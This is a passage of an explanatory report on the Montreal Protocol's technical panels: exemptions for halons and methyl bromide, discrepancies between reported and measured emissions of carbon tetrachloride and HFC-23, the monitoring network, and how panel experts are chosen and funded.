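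Donors may have had less to give, but there is also some evidence that the estimates were too high. The $335 million carried over amounts to 35% of the Fund's budget for 2024–2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat, an earlier task force found in 2017 that the Fund's Executive Committee had approved an average of 16.8% less for projects between 2005 and 2016 than the amounts in its business plans. But even if TEAP's lowest figure were too high by the same proportion, the need would be just over $1 billion. The next limits will provide a better test. Most Article 5 parties must cut HFCs by 10% by January 2029, and all must cut HCFCs by 97.5% by January 2030.

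### Where technical advice stops

TEAP gave the parties a range and did not tell them which figure to choose, because it may not recommend policy. For the same reason, a task force in 2017 did not estimate the cost of closing factories that make HCFC-22, although delegates had asked it to. It said it couldn't because the Executive Committee had not decided whether the owners should be compensated. To give a figure, the task force would have had to assume the outcome of a political decision.

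The line is less clear elsewhere. The parties ask TEAP to recommend whether to grant exemptions and approve destruction technologies. TEAP also makes suggestions they didn't request, using the stock phrase "parties may wish to consider". Its May progress report used the phrase to suggest limiting an exemption for methyl bromide (TEAP, 2026). This reads as advice, although delegates can ignore it without having to reject a recommendation. The methyl bromide committee went further in 2017, when it encouraged Australia to review regulations that held back alternatives, although TEAP is not supposed to judge national regulations.

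This seems a reasonable tradeoff for useful reports. If a committee finds that a substitute works and that only a national rule prevents its use, a report that omitted the rule would mislead readers about what is feasible.

### Essential uses and the halon bank

A government can agree to a complete ban more easily if it can ask for an exception later. In 1992 the parties set out the conditions for one, which appear in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*. A use is essential only if:

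- it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural life
- no technically and economically feasible alternative exists that is acceptable for health and the environment

Even then, the parties should allow new production only if users have taken every economically feasible step to limit the use and its emissions, and if existing stocks can't supply enough of the chemical at the right quality.

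A government nominates a use for exemption at least nine months before the MOP (six for halons), and TEAP must report at least three months before the meeting. TEAP advises on the amount and duration of the exemption, the stocks that users could draw on, and ways to get a substitute sooner. It must also identify uses that no longer qualify for their exemption.

The first test was halons, which developed countries had to stop producing at the end of 1993. Several governments asked for exemptions, and the halons committee advised against them. In November 1993 the parties agreed that developed countries needed no new halon for 1994, because most uses had alternatives and there was enough banked and recycled halon for the others. The condition on stocks was important because aircraft had no good substitute for halon but could use the halon that owners of computer rooms were removing.

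CFCs for asthma inhalers were treated differently. Patients could not wait for manufacturers to develop and license new propellants, and the parties were still authorising some CFCs for inhalers in 2014.

The 1993 refusal left aircraft dependent on a limited supply, so the committee now has to forecast how long that supply will last. The "available" bank in the table is the halon 1301 that other users could release. The rest is in equipment whose owners intend to keep it.

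| Year of forecast | Available bank, tonnes | Earliest run-out | Latest run-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 15,500 | 2036 | 2056 |
| 2018 | 12,500 | 2032 | 2054 |
| 2022 | 7,620 | 2030 | 2049 |
| 2026 | 4,170–8,592 | 2031 | 2039 |

For the 2026 forecast, the committee estimated the halon held in each sector and the share lost each year, then calculated when none would be left. Twenty scenarios gave dates from 2030 to 2042. The committee rejected those that required implausible losses, such as aircraft losing 19% of their halon every year, and settled on 2035, plus or minus four years.

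The middle of the forecast range has moved from 2046 to 2035 in eleven years. TEAP explains that when a system leaks or discharges, its owner refills it from the available bank, so that bank absorbs every user's losses. Between 2015 and 2022 the available bank halved, while the total bank shrank by only 18%. TEAP's explanation is convincing, but the earlier forecasts repeatedly erred in the same direction, which suggests that they did not allow for this effect properly.

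Airlines may therefore need new halon within about a decade. In 2025 the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, raised the possibility of an essential-use nomination for aircraft cargo holds. The 1992 procedure does not suit this case well because each government has to nominate the amount it needs, but aircraft fly between countries and maintenance companies service their halon systems at 123 major sites around the world. TEAP doubts that any single party could work out its yearly need, and has suggested that the parties consider changing the process.

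### Critical uses of methyl bromide

Farmers inject methyl bromide into soil before planting to kill worms, fungi and weeds, and millers use it against insects. A strawberry grower would struggle to show that the crop is necessary for the functioning of society, so in 1997 the parties adopted a separate test in decision IX/6. A use is critical if the nominating government determines that losing methyl bromide would cause "significant market disruption", and if the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that suits the crop and the local circumstances. Users must also limit emissions, draw on stocks first and show that they are working on alternatives.

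This test is much easier to pass because it requires evidence of a disrupted market rather than a threat to health or safety. It also refers to local circumstances, so a method that works in Spain may not count as an alternative in California.

In 2017 Argentina requested 75.4 tonnes for tomatoes in 2018. The committee refused to consider an increase on the previous year's exemption. It then assumed that growers would cover the soil with a plastic film that holds the gas in, which lets them use a smaller dose, and gave them three years to adopt the film. Finally, it took off 10% for growers who could switch to alternatives already on the market. That left 47.7 tonnes, 37% less than Argentina had requested, and the parties granted this amount in November.

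The committee applied standard doses to all nominations, which made it harder for a government to get more simply by asking for more. It was less able to deal with obstacles that governments had created themselves. Canada, for example, asked for 5.261 tonnes of methyl bromide for young strawberry plants. Its growers were allowed to use chloropicrin, another fumigant, in a mixture with methyl bromide but not alone. The committee recorded its concern but recommended the full amount.

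The largest disputes involved the United States. Developed countries were due to stop using methyl bromide in 2005, but the United States asked to keep using almost 40% of its 1991 level. The parties failed to agree at their regular meeting in 2003, so they held their first extraordinary meeting, in Montreal in March 2004. They allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, about 35% of its 1991 level, but limited new production to 30% of that level, with the rest to come from stocks.

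According to the EPA, American companies held stocks of about 13,000 tonnes at the end of 2004, well above the whole exemption for the following year. Environmental groups argued that the United States had little need for new production, but its government wanted to keep a reserve. One of the groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued, but a US appeals court held in 2006 that American courts could not enforce the parties' decisions as law. The committee generally stayed out of the dispute. In 2017 it told the parties that it had not reduced its recommendations to account for stocks, so any deduction was up to them.

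The American exemption shrank almost every year, to about 235 tonnes in 2016, its last year. By 2017 five countries were asking for a total of 297.9 tonnes, and the committee thought that continued supply was becoming a barrier to new methods. The committee received its last nomination in 2025. According to TEAP, the parties have phased out about 62,000 tonnes of methyl bromide over 30 years, including cuts made before the nominations began.

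### The exemption without a review

Quarantine and pre-shipment uses of methyl bromide never had to pass either test. Quarantine treatments keep foreign pests out of a country, and pre-shipment treatments meet an official requirement that goods be free of ordinary pests before export. The treaty does not limit these uses. Governments report how much methyl bromide they use for them but don't have to show that they need it.

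They reported using about 8,000 tonnes in 2024. TEAP has estimated that existing alternatives could replace about 35% of this use, or 2,800 tonnes. That is more than nine times what the five countries nominated in 2017, when the committee was examining requests as small as 2.9 tonnes. TEAP also reports that the amount of methyl bromide in the air stopped falling around 2019, and does not expect much further decline unless emissions from quarantine, pre-shipment or unknown uses fall.

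The exemption also encourages governments to define quarantine broadly. The United States is the only party that counts the treatment of soil for nursery plants as quarantine. Other parties classed it as an ordinary use and phased it out through critical-use nominations. American use for this purpose was as high as 1,476 tonnes in 2009. It appears to have fallen since, but the committee has no accurate data.

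Replacing methyl bromide can require another country's consent. India, for example, requires logs from Uruguay to be fumigated with methyl bromide before shipping, so an exporter with a better method can't use it. The substitutes also have drawbacks. Sulfuryl fluoride is a strong greenhouse gas, and in Türkiye some grain insects have become resistant to phosphine, another widely used fumigant. For pre-shipment uses, however, TEAP considers several alternatives safer than methyl bromide and at least as effective.

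New Zealand shows how quickly a large user of methyl bromide can change. Its reported use fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 tonnes in 2024. After the government tightened the limit on the gas in the air from 5 parts per million to 1, exporters treated logs with phosphine in the ship's hold or stripped off the bark, where the insects live, and ports installed equipment to capture the methyl bromide they still used. Capturing it doubled the cost of treatment, which made removing the bark more competitive. The reduction somewhat overstates the benefit because New Zealand also arranged for some cargoes to be fumigated on arrival in India. China made a similar change with less difficulty. Its use on wooden packaging fell from about 300 tonnes a year in 2012–2014 to 2 tonnes in 2023, after it switched almost entirely to heat treatment.

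### Testing a machine that destroys CFCs

The other notable request of 2026 had a much simpler answer. Canada asked TEAP to evaluate the steam plasma arc, which uses an electric arc and very hot steam to break down unwanted refrigerants. Hydrogen and hydroxyl from the steam react with the refrigerants to form smaller molecules such as carbon monoxide, hydrogen chloride and hydrogen fluoride.

Approval matters because a country that destroys 100 tonnes of a gas by an approved method may make almost 100 extra tonnes of chemicals from the same group that year. If the method let the gas escape, the country could make the extra chemicals without having destroyed the gas.

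TEAP judges a machine mainly by its destruction and removal efficiency:

efficiency = (mass fed in − mass leaving the stack) / mass fed in

A machine must destroy at least 99.99% of concentrated gases, so no more than 10 grams may escape from every 100 kilograms. For gases trapped in foam, the minimum is 95%. The machine must also be able to process at least one kilogram an hour. TEAP checks for dioxins, acid gases and other pollutants as well, but the parties use only the destruction efficiency for approval and leave the other emissions to national regulators.

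Three members of the medical and chemicals committee separately examined Canada's data, some of which was confidential. They asked for clarifications and revised their evaluations, and two other experts then reviewed the work. In the destruction process, less than a gram escaped from every 100 kilograms of CFC-11, CFC-12, HCFC-22 or HFC-134a. Canada said it had tested more than 60 compounds, including some that contain bromine, but it supplied no data on the bromine compounds. TEAP therefore recommended approving the process for concentrated CFCs, HCFCs and most HFCs, but not for halons, which contain bromine. The parties followed this advice in November.

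### Whether the findings have been too cautious

The plasma finding is about as sound as a feasibility finding can be. The parties had fixed the threshold beforehand, the machine had been tested, and the committee mostly limited its conclusion to what the data covered. It did extend the result to CFCs and HFCs for which it had seen no data, which is reasonable for chemically similar gases. Whether there is an alternative to methyl bromide for tomatoes has no single answer, because it depends on the soil, the price of the crop, the pesticides the government has approved and how much trouble growers are expected to accept. A committee can still make its judgment easier to check by stating the assumed dose and the time allowed for a change, as the methyl bromide committee did for Argentina.

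TEAP and its predecessor have often underestimated how fast industry could move. In 1989 the technical panel thought it was feasible to cut CFCs by at least 95% by 2000, which many people considered ambitious. Developed countries ended almost all CFC production by January 1996. American growers were allowed 8,942 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2005 on the grounds that they had no feasible alternative, but in 2017 they managed without an exemption.

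Judgments of feasibility tend to be cautious because a committee can vouch only for what engineers have already tried, while a limit usually takes effect years later, when they have had time and a reason to try more. The findings also affect whether industries develop and adopt substitutes. If a committee finds that no substitute exists, the old chemical stays on sale and fewer companies invest in a new one. The methyl bromide committee made essentially this complaint about continued supply in 2017. The opposite happened with solvents, when experts who had found substitutes went on to spread them through their industries.

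Aviation is the main counterexample to the general rule that experts are too pessimistic. ICAO had planned to require a halon replacement in the cargo holds of new aircraft designs from around 2024, but in 2025 its assembly asked for a revised date because no replacement was ready. Aircraft manufacturers are small buyers compared with electronics makers and need years to certify a new system, so few companies stand to profit from developing one. The halon committee's forecasts of supply were also too optimistic. Relying on that general rule here could have left aircraft without adequate fire protection.

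For most uses, however, the parties can limit the harm from excessive caution by setting an early deadline and handling the difficult cases through exemptions. A mistaken finding then delays the phase-out of one use instead of all of them. This worked well for halons in 1993, when the deadline passed and developed countries turned out to need no new production for the following year. It worked less well for methyl bromide in the United States, because the exemption initially covered more than a third of the earlier use. It can't work for quarantine and pre-shipment uses until governments have to justify the exemption. The first change there may come from the market, because the only American company that still makes methyl bromide has said it will stop at the end of 2026, and the United States is one of the two largest users.

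## Checking industry figures against the atmosphere

TEAP's emissions estimates mostly start from figures that companies give to governments, which pass them on to the Ozone Secretariat. If a factory leaks more than its owner reports, TEAP will probably underestimate the emissions. The SAP can estimate the same emissions from air measurements, which don't depend on the owner's honesty or record-keeping. If the two estimates differ by more than their margins of error, it usually means that a reported figure is wrong or that nobody has counted one of the sources. Scientists found unexpected CFC-11 emissions this way in 2018.

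### Two estimates of the same emissions

A bottom-up estimate adds up emissions from known sources. For a feedstock, TEAP multiplies reported production by the share it thinks escapes. For a refrigerant, it also has to estimate how fast old equipment leaks.

A top-down estimate starts from the concentration of the gas. The simplest version treats the atmosphere as a single box and runs the SAP's model for projecting concentrations in reverse. A year's emissions equal the increase in the mass of the gas, B, plus the amount that broke down, which depends on its lifetime, τ:

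E = ΔB + B/τ

HFC-23, the by-product of HCFC-22 factories, is a good example. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, a report for the SAP, give its average concentration in 2023 as 36.8 parts per trillion, 0.97 more than in 2022. One part per trillion of HFC-23 weighs about 12,400 tonnes. Its lifetime is 222 years, according to IISD, the institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The calculation is therefore:

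- increase: 0.97 × 12,400 ≈ 12,000 tonnes
- breakdown: 36.8 × 12,400 / 222 ≈ 2,100 tonnes
- emissions: about 14,100 tonnes

Montzka and colleagues estimated HFC-23 emissions of 14,200 ± 700 tonnes, using a model that divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes by latitude and height. Governments reported 959 tonnes from their factories for the same year. If emissions had totaled only 959 tonnes, HFC-23 would have broken down faster than industry released it, and its concentration would have fallen by about 0.09 parts per trillion.

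An error in the lifetime of HFC-23 would hardly change this result, because breakdown accounts for only about a seventh of the total. The lifetime matters more for carbon tetrachloride. The atmosphere held roughly 2.1 million tonnes of it around 2020. With a lifetime of 26 years, the value in the SAP's 2014 assessment, about 81,000 tonnes would break down each year. A 2016 review by Qing Liang, Paul Newman and Stefan Reimann raised the lifetime to 33 years, which lowers the breakdown to about 64,000 tonnes. The same atmospheric measurements then give an estimate of annual emissions that is about 17,000 tonnes lower.

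### The carbon tetrachloride gap

In 1990 the parties urged each other to minimise emissions from feedstocks. In 1994 TEAP estimated these emissions at about 0.5% of production at well-designed, well-managed existing plants, and it expected total feedstock emissions to fall by 2000. This forecast was reasonable at the time, because carbon tetrachloride was mainly a feedstock for CFC-11 and CFC-12, which developed countries were about to stop making.

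Reported use of ODSs as feedstock rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). Manufacturers now turn HCFC-22 into polymers such as PTFE, the coating on non-stick pans, and HCFC-142b into a polymer for car batteries. They use carbon tetrachloride to make HFOs, the refrigerants that are replacing HFCs. The Kigali Amendment, which phases down HFCs, has therefore increased demand for carbon tetrachloride, which the parties had largely tried to eliminate.

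From 2010, the parties banned the uses of carbon tetrachloride that release it into the air, but emissions stayed at several tens of thousands of tonnes a year until at least 2023. Researchers added up a 0.5% leak from feedstock, the carbon tetrachloride that forms when factories make PVC plastic, and losses from landfills and other old sites, but the total was far too small. A longer estimate of the gas's lifetime in the atmosphere explained part of the shortfall, and a higher leak rate explained more of it. Researchers now estimate that 4.3% of production leaks, with 2% escaping while factories make the carbon tetrachloride and 2.3% while they use it.

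Reimann and colleagues include 21,000 tonnes of "legacy and unexplained" carbon tetrachloride emissions for 2022 in their projections, and assume that these will fall by 5% a year.

Measured emissions of CFC-113, CFC-114 and methyl chloroform have also been higher than expected. Little of these chemicals remains in old equipment, so most of the emissions must come from feedstocks or by-products. For feedstocks other than carbon tetrachloride, TEAP's more recent bottom-up emissions estimate is 3.6%, with 2.5% during production, 0.5% during distribution and 0.6% during conversion into the final product. The SAP's 2022 report gave 2–4%.

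### Three futures for feedstocks

Reimann and colleagues compared three scenarios with the same growth in feedstock use but different leak rates from 2024 onward. The emissions in the table include gas from old equipment and other sources. The last column gives the year when mid-latitude EESC returns to its 1980 level.

| Scenario | Leak rate | Emissions in 2050, tonnes of CFC-11 equivalent | Return year |
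|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 3.6% (4.3% for carbon tetrachloride) | 63,000 (55,000–75,000) | 2073 (2072–2077) |
| Low | 0.5% | 30,000 | 2066 |
| Zero | 0% | 15,000 | 2065 |

The low and zero scenarios are only a year apart, so governments could get most of the benefit without banning feedstock use if they brought every plant down to the leak rate that TEAP described in 1994. Carbon tetrachloride would be the best place to start, followed by CFC-113. The lower leak rate would also avoid emissions equivalent to about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2050, or about 0.8% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2024.

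The seven-year delay between the first two scenarios ranges from 6 to 11 years, depending on how fast feedstock use grows. In the main case, carbon tetrachloride use grows by 4% a year until 2034 and then stays level, while HCFC-22 feedstock use grows by 4% a year until 2050. If the use of every feedstock kept growing at its recent rate until 2050, the delay would be well over ten years. But a European restriction on HFOs because of trifluoroacetic acid could reduce demand for carbon tetrachloride and shorten the delay.

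The range does not cover uncertainty about the leak rates, which may matter more. TEAP has discussed a leak rate of 26% for the halon 1301 that factories use to make an insecticide. Reimann and colleagues found no conclusive evidence for that rate and used 3.6%, but a rate of 26% would add another four years.

### The industry's response

In June 2026 a fluorocarbon industry website published a reply, *Emissions of ozone depleting substances used as feedstocks* (2026). It questions several of the inputs to the calculation but does not dispute the calculation itself. The 3.6% rate comes from a "most likely" range of 1.5% to 6.1%. If all feedstocks leaked at 1.5%, the delay would be very roughly two years, and at 6.1% it would probably exceed ten.

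The article also points out that air measurements support only the lower end of the SAP's estimate of 2–4%. The 2% figure comes from methyl chloroform, for which scientists divided measured emissions by reported production. The 4% figure is a standard assumption from the IPCC's guidelines for fluorochemical factories. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found that the oceans had probably begun to release methyl chloroform, which could account for up to 30% of the emissions scientists had inferred. Subtracting 30% would reduce the leak rate from 2% to 1.4%, which is still almost three times the 1994 figure.

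Two other points in the article are less persuasive. One is that feedstock use weighted by ODP was lower in 2022 than in 1993, because much of the growth since then has been in HCFC-22, which does less damage per tonne. This is a fair correction to the 163% figure, which counts tonnes. But the 1993 total included feedstock for CFCs that were about to be phased out, and the projected delay already accounts for each gas's potency.

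The article also gives an emission rate of 0.03% for feedstock use in the European Union in 2024. If that is right, 0.5% is achievable. But the rate is based on what companies report, and the EU accounts for less than 5% of the world's feedstock production and use, as the article acknowledges.

### Why the low figure lasted

The treaty doesn't limit feedstocks, so no country's compliance depended on the leak rate. Governments also don't have to report how much feedstock escapes. TEAP's 1994 figure described well-run plants and drew on industry estimates, but it came to be used for all plants. The forecast that emissions would decline gave officials a further reason not to revisit the figure.

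Other emissions probably hid the leaks too. If factories used 200,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride as feedstock in a year, a leak of 0.5% would release 1,000 tonnes and a leak of 4.3% would release 8,600. The difference of 7,600 tonnes is less than half the change that came from revising the lifetime. Scientists could hardly have detected it in the total while other users were still releasing much larger amounts. The leaks became detectable only after the bans had removed most of the other sources.

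The parties have been slow to respond. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that a contact group on feedstock uses failed to reach agreement at the MOP in November 2025. The Ozone Secretariat's list of agenda items for November 2026 had no separate item on the subject.

### The missing HFC-23

Factories that make HCFC-22 also generate HFC-23, in amounts equal to 1–4% of the HCFC-22. They can capture and destroy the HFC-23, and the Kigali Amendment requires parties to destroy it "to the extent practicable" and report what they emit.

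Between 1995 and 2014, HFC-23 emissions estimated from industry reports differed from those estimated from atmospheric measurements by an average of 700 tonnes a year, which was within the margin of error. During part of this period, factories in developing countries earned money for destroying HFC-23 under the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme that verified the destruction. From 2015, a small number of Article 5 parties reported that they were destroying much more, an increase of over 15,000 tonnes a year. Measured emissions should have dropped sharply, but they rose to about 17,000 tonnes a year in 2018 and 2019 and have since settled at around 14,000.

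TEAP's medical and chemicals committee drafted its part of the 2026 joint update between March and August, and SAP experts supplied the atmospheric figures and reviewed the draft. The accounts in TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) are roughly as follows.

| Source | HFC-23, tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| By-product of HCFC and HFC factories, as reported for 2024 | 1,003 |
| Production of ingredients for PTFE and similar polymers | 100–1,000 |
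| Other known industrial sources and uses | 400–1,500 |
| Formation in the air from other gases | under 200 |
| Emissions inferred from measurements | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

This leaves about 10,000 tonnes a year unexplained. The gas has a global warming potential of 14,800, so that amount is equivalent to almost 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, similar to the annual greenhouse gas emissions of the Netherlands.

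A fault in the measurements is very unlikely. A Canadian satellite measured HFC-23 rising by 1.03 parts per trillion a year between 2012 and 2024, and ground stations measured 1.07. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also shrank after 2019, as it should if emissions in the north were falling.

TEAP concluded that errors in its estimates for the other sources could not explain the gap either, and it questioned whether the parties' reports were complete. Several members of the committee that drafted this conclusion work for companies that make fluorochemicals. The conclusion is more credible because they had some reason to attribute the gap to errors in the atmospheric models instead.

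The reported destruction may be too high, or an unknown source may have started around 2015, though TEAP has found no sign of one. Reported destruction reached 23,000 tonnes in 2023, about twice the gap, so a good part of it must be real even if every unexplained tonne came from HCFC-22 factories. The estimates agreed while the UN scheme was verifying destruction and diverged when countries reported large new reductions outside it. This suggests that the reports overstate destruction, but it does not prove that any government lied.

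The reports are also hard to compare. For 2023, India reported zero emissions from five facilities, while China reported 902 tonnes from 23, or about 39 tonnes each. TEAP could not fully explain such differences between countries, and was not confident that all parties use the same method. In *Decision XXXVII/2*, the parties invited governments that had not yet described their methods to do so voluntarily by February 2026. Only China, the European Union, Peru and Russia sent further information.

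The MOP's November 2026 decision, as the Ozone Secretariat described it, also leaves data sharing voluntary. The further analysis the MOP requested from the SAP may narrow down where the gas comes from, but air measurements alone can't show whether a particular factory's incinerator was switched off. Somebody would have to inspect the factory or its records to find that out.

### Where nobody is measuring

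A handful of remote stations is enough to estimate total global emissions, but locating a source requires a station downwind of it. That station records short peaks in concentration when the wind blows from an industrial region, and modellers trace the air back to work out which emissions would have produced them.

Most of the regional evidence on HFC-23 comes from one station, Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju. Scientists used its data to estimate that eastern China emitted 5,600 ± 700 tonnes in 2023, about 40% of the world total and over six times what China reported for the whole country. South Korea had reported zero emissions from its one factory, but the measurements implied that the country as a whole emitted about 230 tonnes, some of which may come from other sources, such as electronics factories. Outside Asia, measured emissions from seven countries in north-western Europe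 were about 150 tonnes, compared with about 20 in their latest reports to the UN climate convention. Measured emissions from Australia were lower than the government had reported.

The regional estimates for 2023 total only 6,100 tonnes, or 43% of global emissions. Montzka and colleagues had no recent regional estimates for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States. Those countries generated just 7% of the reported HFC-23, so if the missing gas comes from HCFC-22 factories, much of it may come from parts of China outside the range of the Gosan station. If it comes from an unknown source, that source could be almost anywhere.

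The stations behind the global figures are also unevenly spread. Reimann and colleagues used data from 15 sites in two networks, one run by AGAGE, an international research collaboration, and the other by NOAA. Only four sites are south of the equator, two of them in Antarctica, and none is on the mainland of Africa, Asia or South America. This coverage is adequate for a global average but makes it hard to tell, for instance, whether a new factory in southern Africa or South America is leaking.

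Existing coverage could also shrink. The Canadian satellite, launched in 2003, is well past its planned two-year life. In 2025 the US administration proposed to end funding for the NOAA laboratory that runs one of the two ground networks. A gap in a station's record is difficult to fill because missed air samples cannot be collected later.

By August 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, an advisory committee had identified ten regions and locations where new stations would fill gaps in the network, and was evaluating five of them first. The Secretariat had an online tool for estimating the cost of a station, and the Multilateral Fund had opened a funding window. But at the MOP in November, delegates could not agree on the operating arrangements for countries that might host the stations, so they adopted no decision.

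Besides funding, delegates discussed who would run the stations, who could use the data and who would be liable. Host governments have reason to care about data use and liability, because a station may detect an unreported source in the host's own country or a neighbour's. Countries worried about this could have stayed out of a voluntary scheme, so an agreement in Kigali might not have put stations where the SAP most needs them.

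## Nomination, consensus and developing-country experts

The regions with the fewest monitoring stations also supply few of the scientists who interpret the measurements. The Ozone Secretariat expected 66 people at the SAP's review meeting in July 2026, and was paying for six experts from Article 5 parties to attend. Almost half of TEAP's members come from Article 5 parties. The parties have set a target for this share and control who joins TEAP, but they leave the membership of the other two panels largely to scientists.

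### Who picks whom

A party that wants someone on TEAP nominates the person through its national focal point, the official who deals with the Ozone Secretariat. The MOP appoints members for up to four years and can reappoint them any number of times if their governments nominate them again. Under the terms of reference published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, TEAP may look for candidates itself, but the candidates' focal points have to agree. The MOP makes appointments and reappointments by formal decision, as it did in Bangkok in 2024, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2024).

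Current representatives of a party may not serve. This rule seems to exclude delegates but not all officials, since Bella Maranion, one of TEAP's three co-chairs, works for the EPA.

The co-chairs of each committee appoint its other members for up to four years, in consultation with TEAP. They can suggest experts to a government or consider those the government proposes, but they must consult its focal point in both cases. The terms of reference do not specify what happens if the focal point objects. For a task force, TEAP's co-chairs can make the nominations themselves.

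Governments control entry to TEAP, although its members are not allowed to take instructions from them. A member who embarrasses their government could lose the seat at the next renewal without anyone having to give a reason. But government approval also makes it harder for delegates to dismiss the panel as a group of strangers.

Only TEAP has terms of reference of this kind. The parties have also taken decisions on appointing the panels' co-chairs, which the Ozone Secretariat's index lists separately from its *Decisions on establishment and organisation of assessment panels*. Below the co-chairs, scientists mostly choose each other. For example, the SAP's steering committee proposes authors and reviewers. The parties have not adopted comparable rules on how the EEAP chooses its members, how long they serve or how many should come from developing countries. Its co-chairs and members presumably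 recruit people whose research they already know.

### Advertising for experts

At least once a year, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) publishes a "matrix of needed expertise" for governments, which lists the skills each committee lacks and where it would like the experts to come from. In the matrix in TEAP's May 2026 progress report, the fire suppression committee wanted someone from Pakistan who knows about halons on merchant ships and how to recover them when the ships are scrapped, and the foams committee wanted an expert on making extruded polystyrene in India and China.

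The matrix also shows gaps in expertise on subjects where emissions are in dispute. The medical and chemicals committee needed people who knew how factories around the world make and use carbon tetrachloride. The fire suppression committee needed an expert on the use of halon 1301 as a feedstock, because the leak rate from that use is still uncertain.

Governments don't have to follow the matrix. On the nomination form, the focal point ticks yes or no to show whether they have consulted it and whether they have consulted TEAP. The terms of reference don't prevent a party from nominating someone whose skills TEAP already has.

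### Consensus behind closed doors

TEAP and its committees write their reports by consensus, revising each draft until all members can accept it. If some still disagree, the report "must reflect any minority views appropriately". The terms of reference do not define "appropriately", so members have to decide how much space to give a dissent and whether to name the dissenters.

This protection matters most when a committee has to agree on a single number, such as the tonnes of methyl bromide that a country's growers need. If a few members thought the number was far too high, delegates would want to know that before approving funding or granting an exemption.

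Outsiders cannot easily tell how often members disagree. TEAP and its committees admit no observers, and only members and people they designate may see drafts. A report without a minority view may mean that everyone agreed, or that the dissenters accepted vaguer wording. The SAP and the EEAP routinely send their drafts to outside reviewers. The main public check on TEAP comes after publication, when anyone may send comments to a committee's co-chairs, who must respond.

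Secrecy makes it easier for an engineer to admit that a trial failed, because no journalist or customer is in the room, and it keeps delegates from pressing for changes to a draft that they haven't seen. But a company whose employee sits on a committee sees the committee's conclusions earlier than a competitor without a seat, even though members are not allowed to exploit what they learn.

The two-thirds majority that can dismiss a member of TEAP can also dismiss members of its committees and task forces, including co-chairs. The terms list no grounds for dismissal, so in principle such a majority could remove a persistent dissenter. But the member can appeal, and TEAP's co-chairs must inform the government concerned, so this would be difficult to do quietly.

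The parties have also intervened in a committee's procedures when its findings became contentious. At the extraordinary meeting of March 2004, where they argued over the American exemption for methyl bromide, they decided on a review of the methyl bromide committee's working procedures and terms of reference.

### Who has the seats

The table is based on the Ozone Secretariat's figures for 2026, except for the TEAP row, which uses TEAP's own count. That count includes the committees' co-chairs, who are also counted in the committee rows.

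| Body | Experts, including co-chairs | From Article 5 parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP (review meeting) | 66 | 6 | 9% |
| EEAP | 34 | 6 | 18% |
| TEAP | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| Foams committee | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| Fire suppression committee | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| Medical and chemicals committee | 39 | 15 | 38% |
| Methyl bromide committee | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Refrigeration committee | 42 | 18 | 43% |

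The SAP's row is the least certain because it counts only the six experts whose travel the Secretariat funds, and others may have paid their own way. The EEAP has two co-chairs, both from developed countries, and 32 other members.

The Secretariat lists 22 members of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), including three co-chairs. TEAP counts 21, and its membership list contains 21 names. The list's numbering skips the number 13 and so ends at 22, which probably explains the difference.

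The terms of reference set a goal that about 50% of the members of TEAP and its committees come from Article 5 parties. Only the methyl bromide committee reaches it, but the others are much closer than the SAP or the EEAP, which have no such goal. Developing countries hold a slightly smaller share of the leading positions, with five of the 13 committee co-chairs.

"Article 5 party" is also a broad category, so a committee could reach 50% Article 5 membership without including anyone who has repaired air conditioners in a small, poor country. According to TEAP's membership lists, China has 14 people on the committees and all of Africa has ten, four of them from south of the Sahara. Of the ten Article 5 members of TEAP itself, three are from Brazil, two are from China, and only one, Omar Abdelaziz of Egypt, is from Africa.

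The figures also count experts by the party they are listed under, which may not be where they work. At least five of the 18 Article 5 members of the refrigeration committee have employers based in Europe or the United States, including a university in Birmingham, a company in Bologna and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These five may still know their home countries well, but the count somewhat overstates how many members deal with conditions there every day.

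### What it costs to take part

The Montreal Protocol Trust Fund pays for flights and daily expenses when experts from Article 5 parties attend meetings. It does not pay anyone for their time. In 2025 it spent $316,434 on 78 trips to panel and committee meetings, or about $4,100 a trip. It spent another $63,102 to bring experts to that year's OEWG and MOP. From 2022 to 2025 the two kinds of travel cost about $1.3 million, more than ten times what the panels spent on venues and catering.

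Experts from developed countries usually have to find their own travel money, although projects funded by the European Union have helped some of them. TEAP reported in May 2026 that more experts from these countries were struggling to find the money. Some governments nominate experts without paying for their travel, and some companies no longer give employees the money or time off. TEAP asked for funding that does not depend on whether a member comes from a developed or developing country. When Barbados asked in July how many experts from developed countries needed help, TEAP had no estimate, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

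One trip a year for each of the committees' 78 members from developed countries would cost roughly $316,000 at the average 2025 cost per trip. That would double the trust fund's spending on experts' travel to panel meetings. It is about 5% of a yearly budget to which many parties already fail to pay their full share.

Unpaid time may be a bigger obstacle than airfares. TEAP's members can spend up to half their working time on the panel. A university or a large manufacturer may be able to spare someone for that much time, but a person who runs a small repair business probably can't. The foams committee has found attendance especially difficult for members who own companies. Online meetings avoid travel, but they have to be short because members live in widely different time zones.

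TEAP also works only in English, which keeps costs down and lets members edit one text together. The nomination form asks for a good command of spoken and written English, so a government may have to pass over its best engineer for one who speaks better English.

Money and language explain less of the shortage of developing-country experts on the Scientific Assessment Panel. The panel assesses published research on the atmosphere, much of it from laboratories with expensive instruments and models, and most of these laboratories are in developed countries. More travel funding would not change that quickly. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel can recruit more evenly because the knowledge it needs also comes from factories, farms and repair workshops in developing countries.

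### Whether seats bring influence

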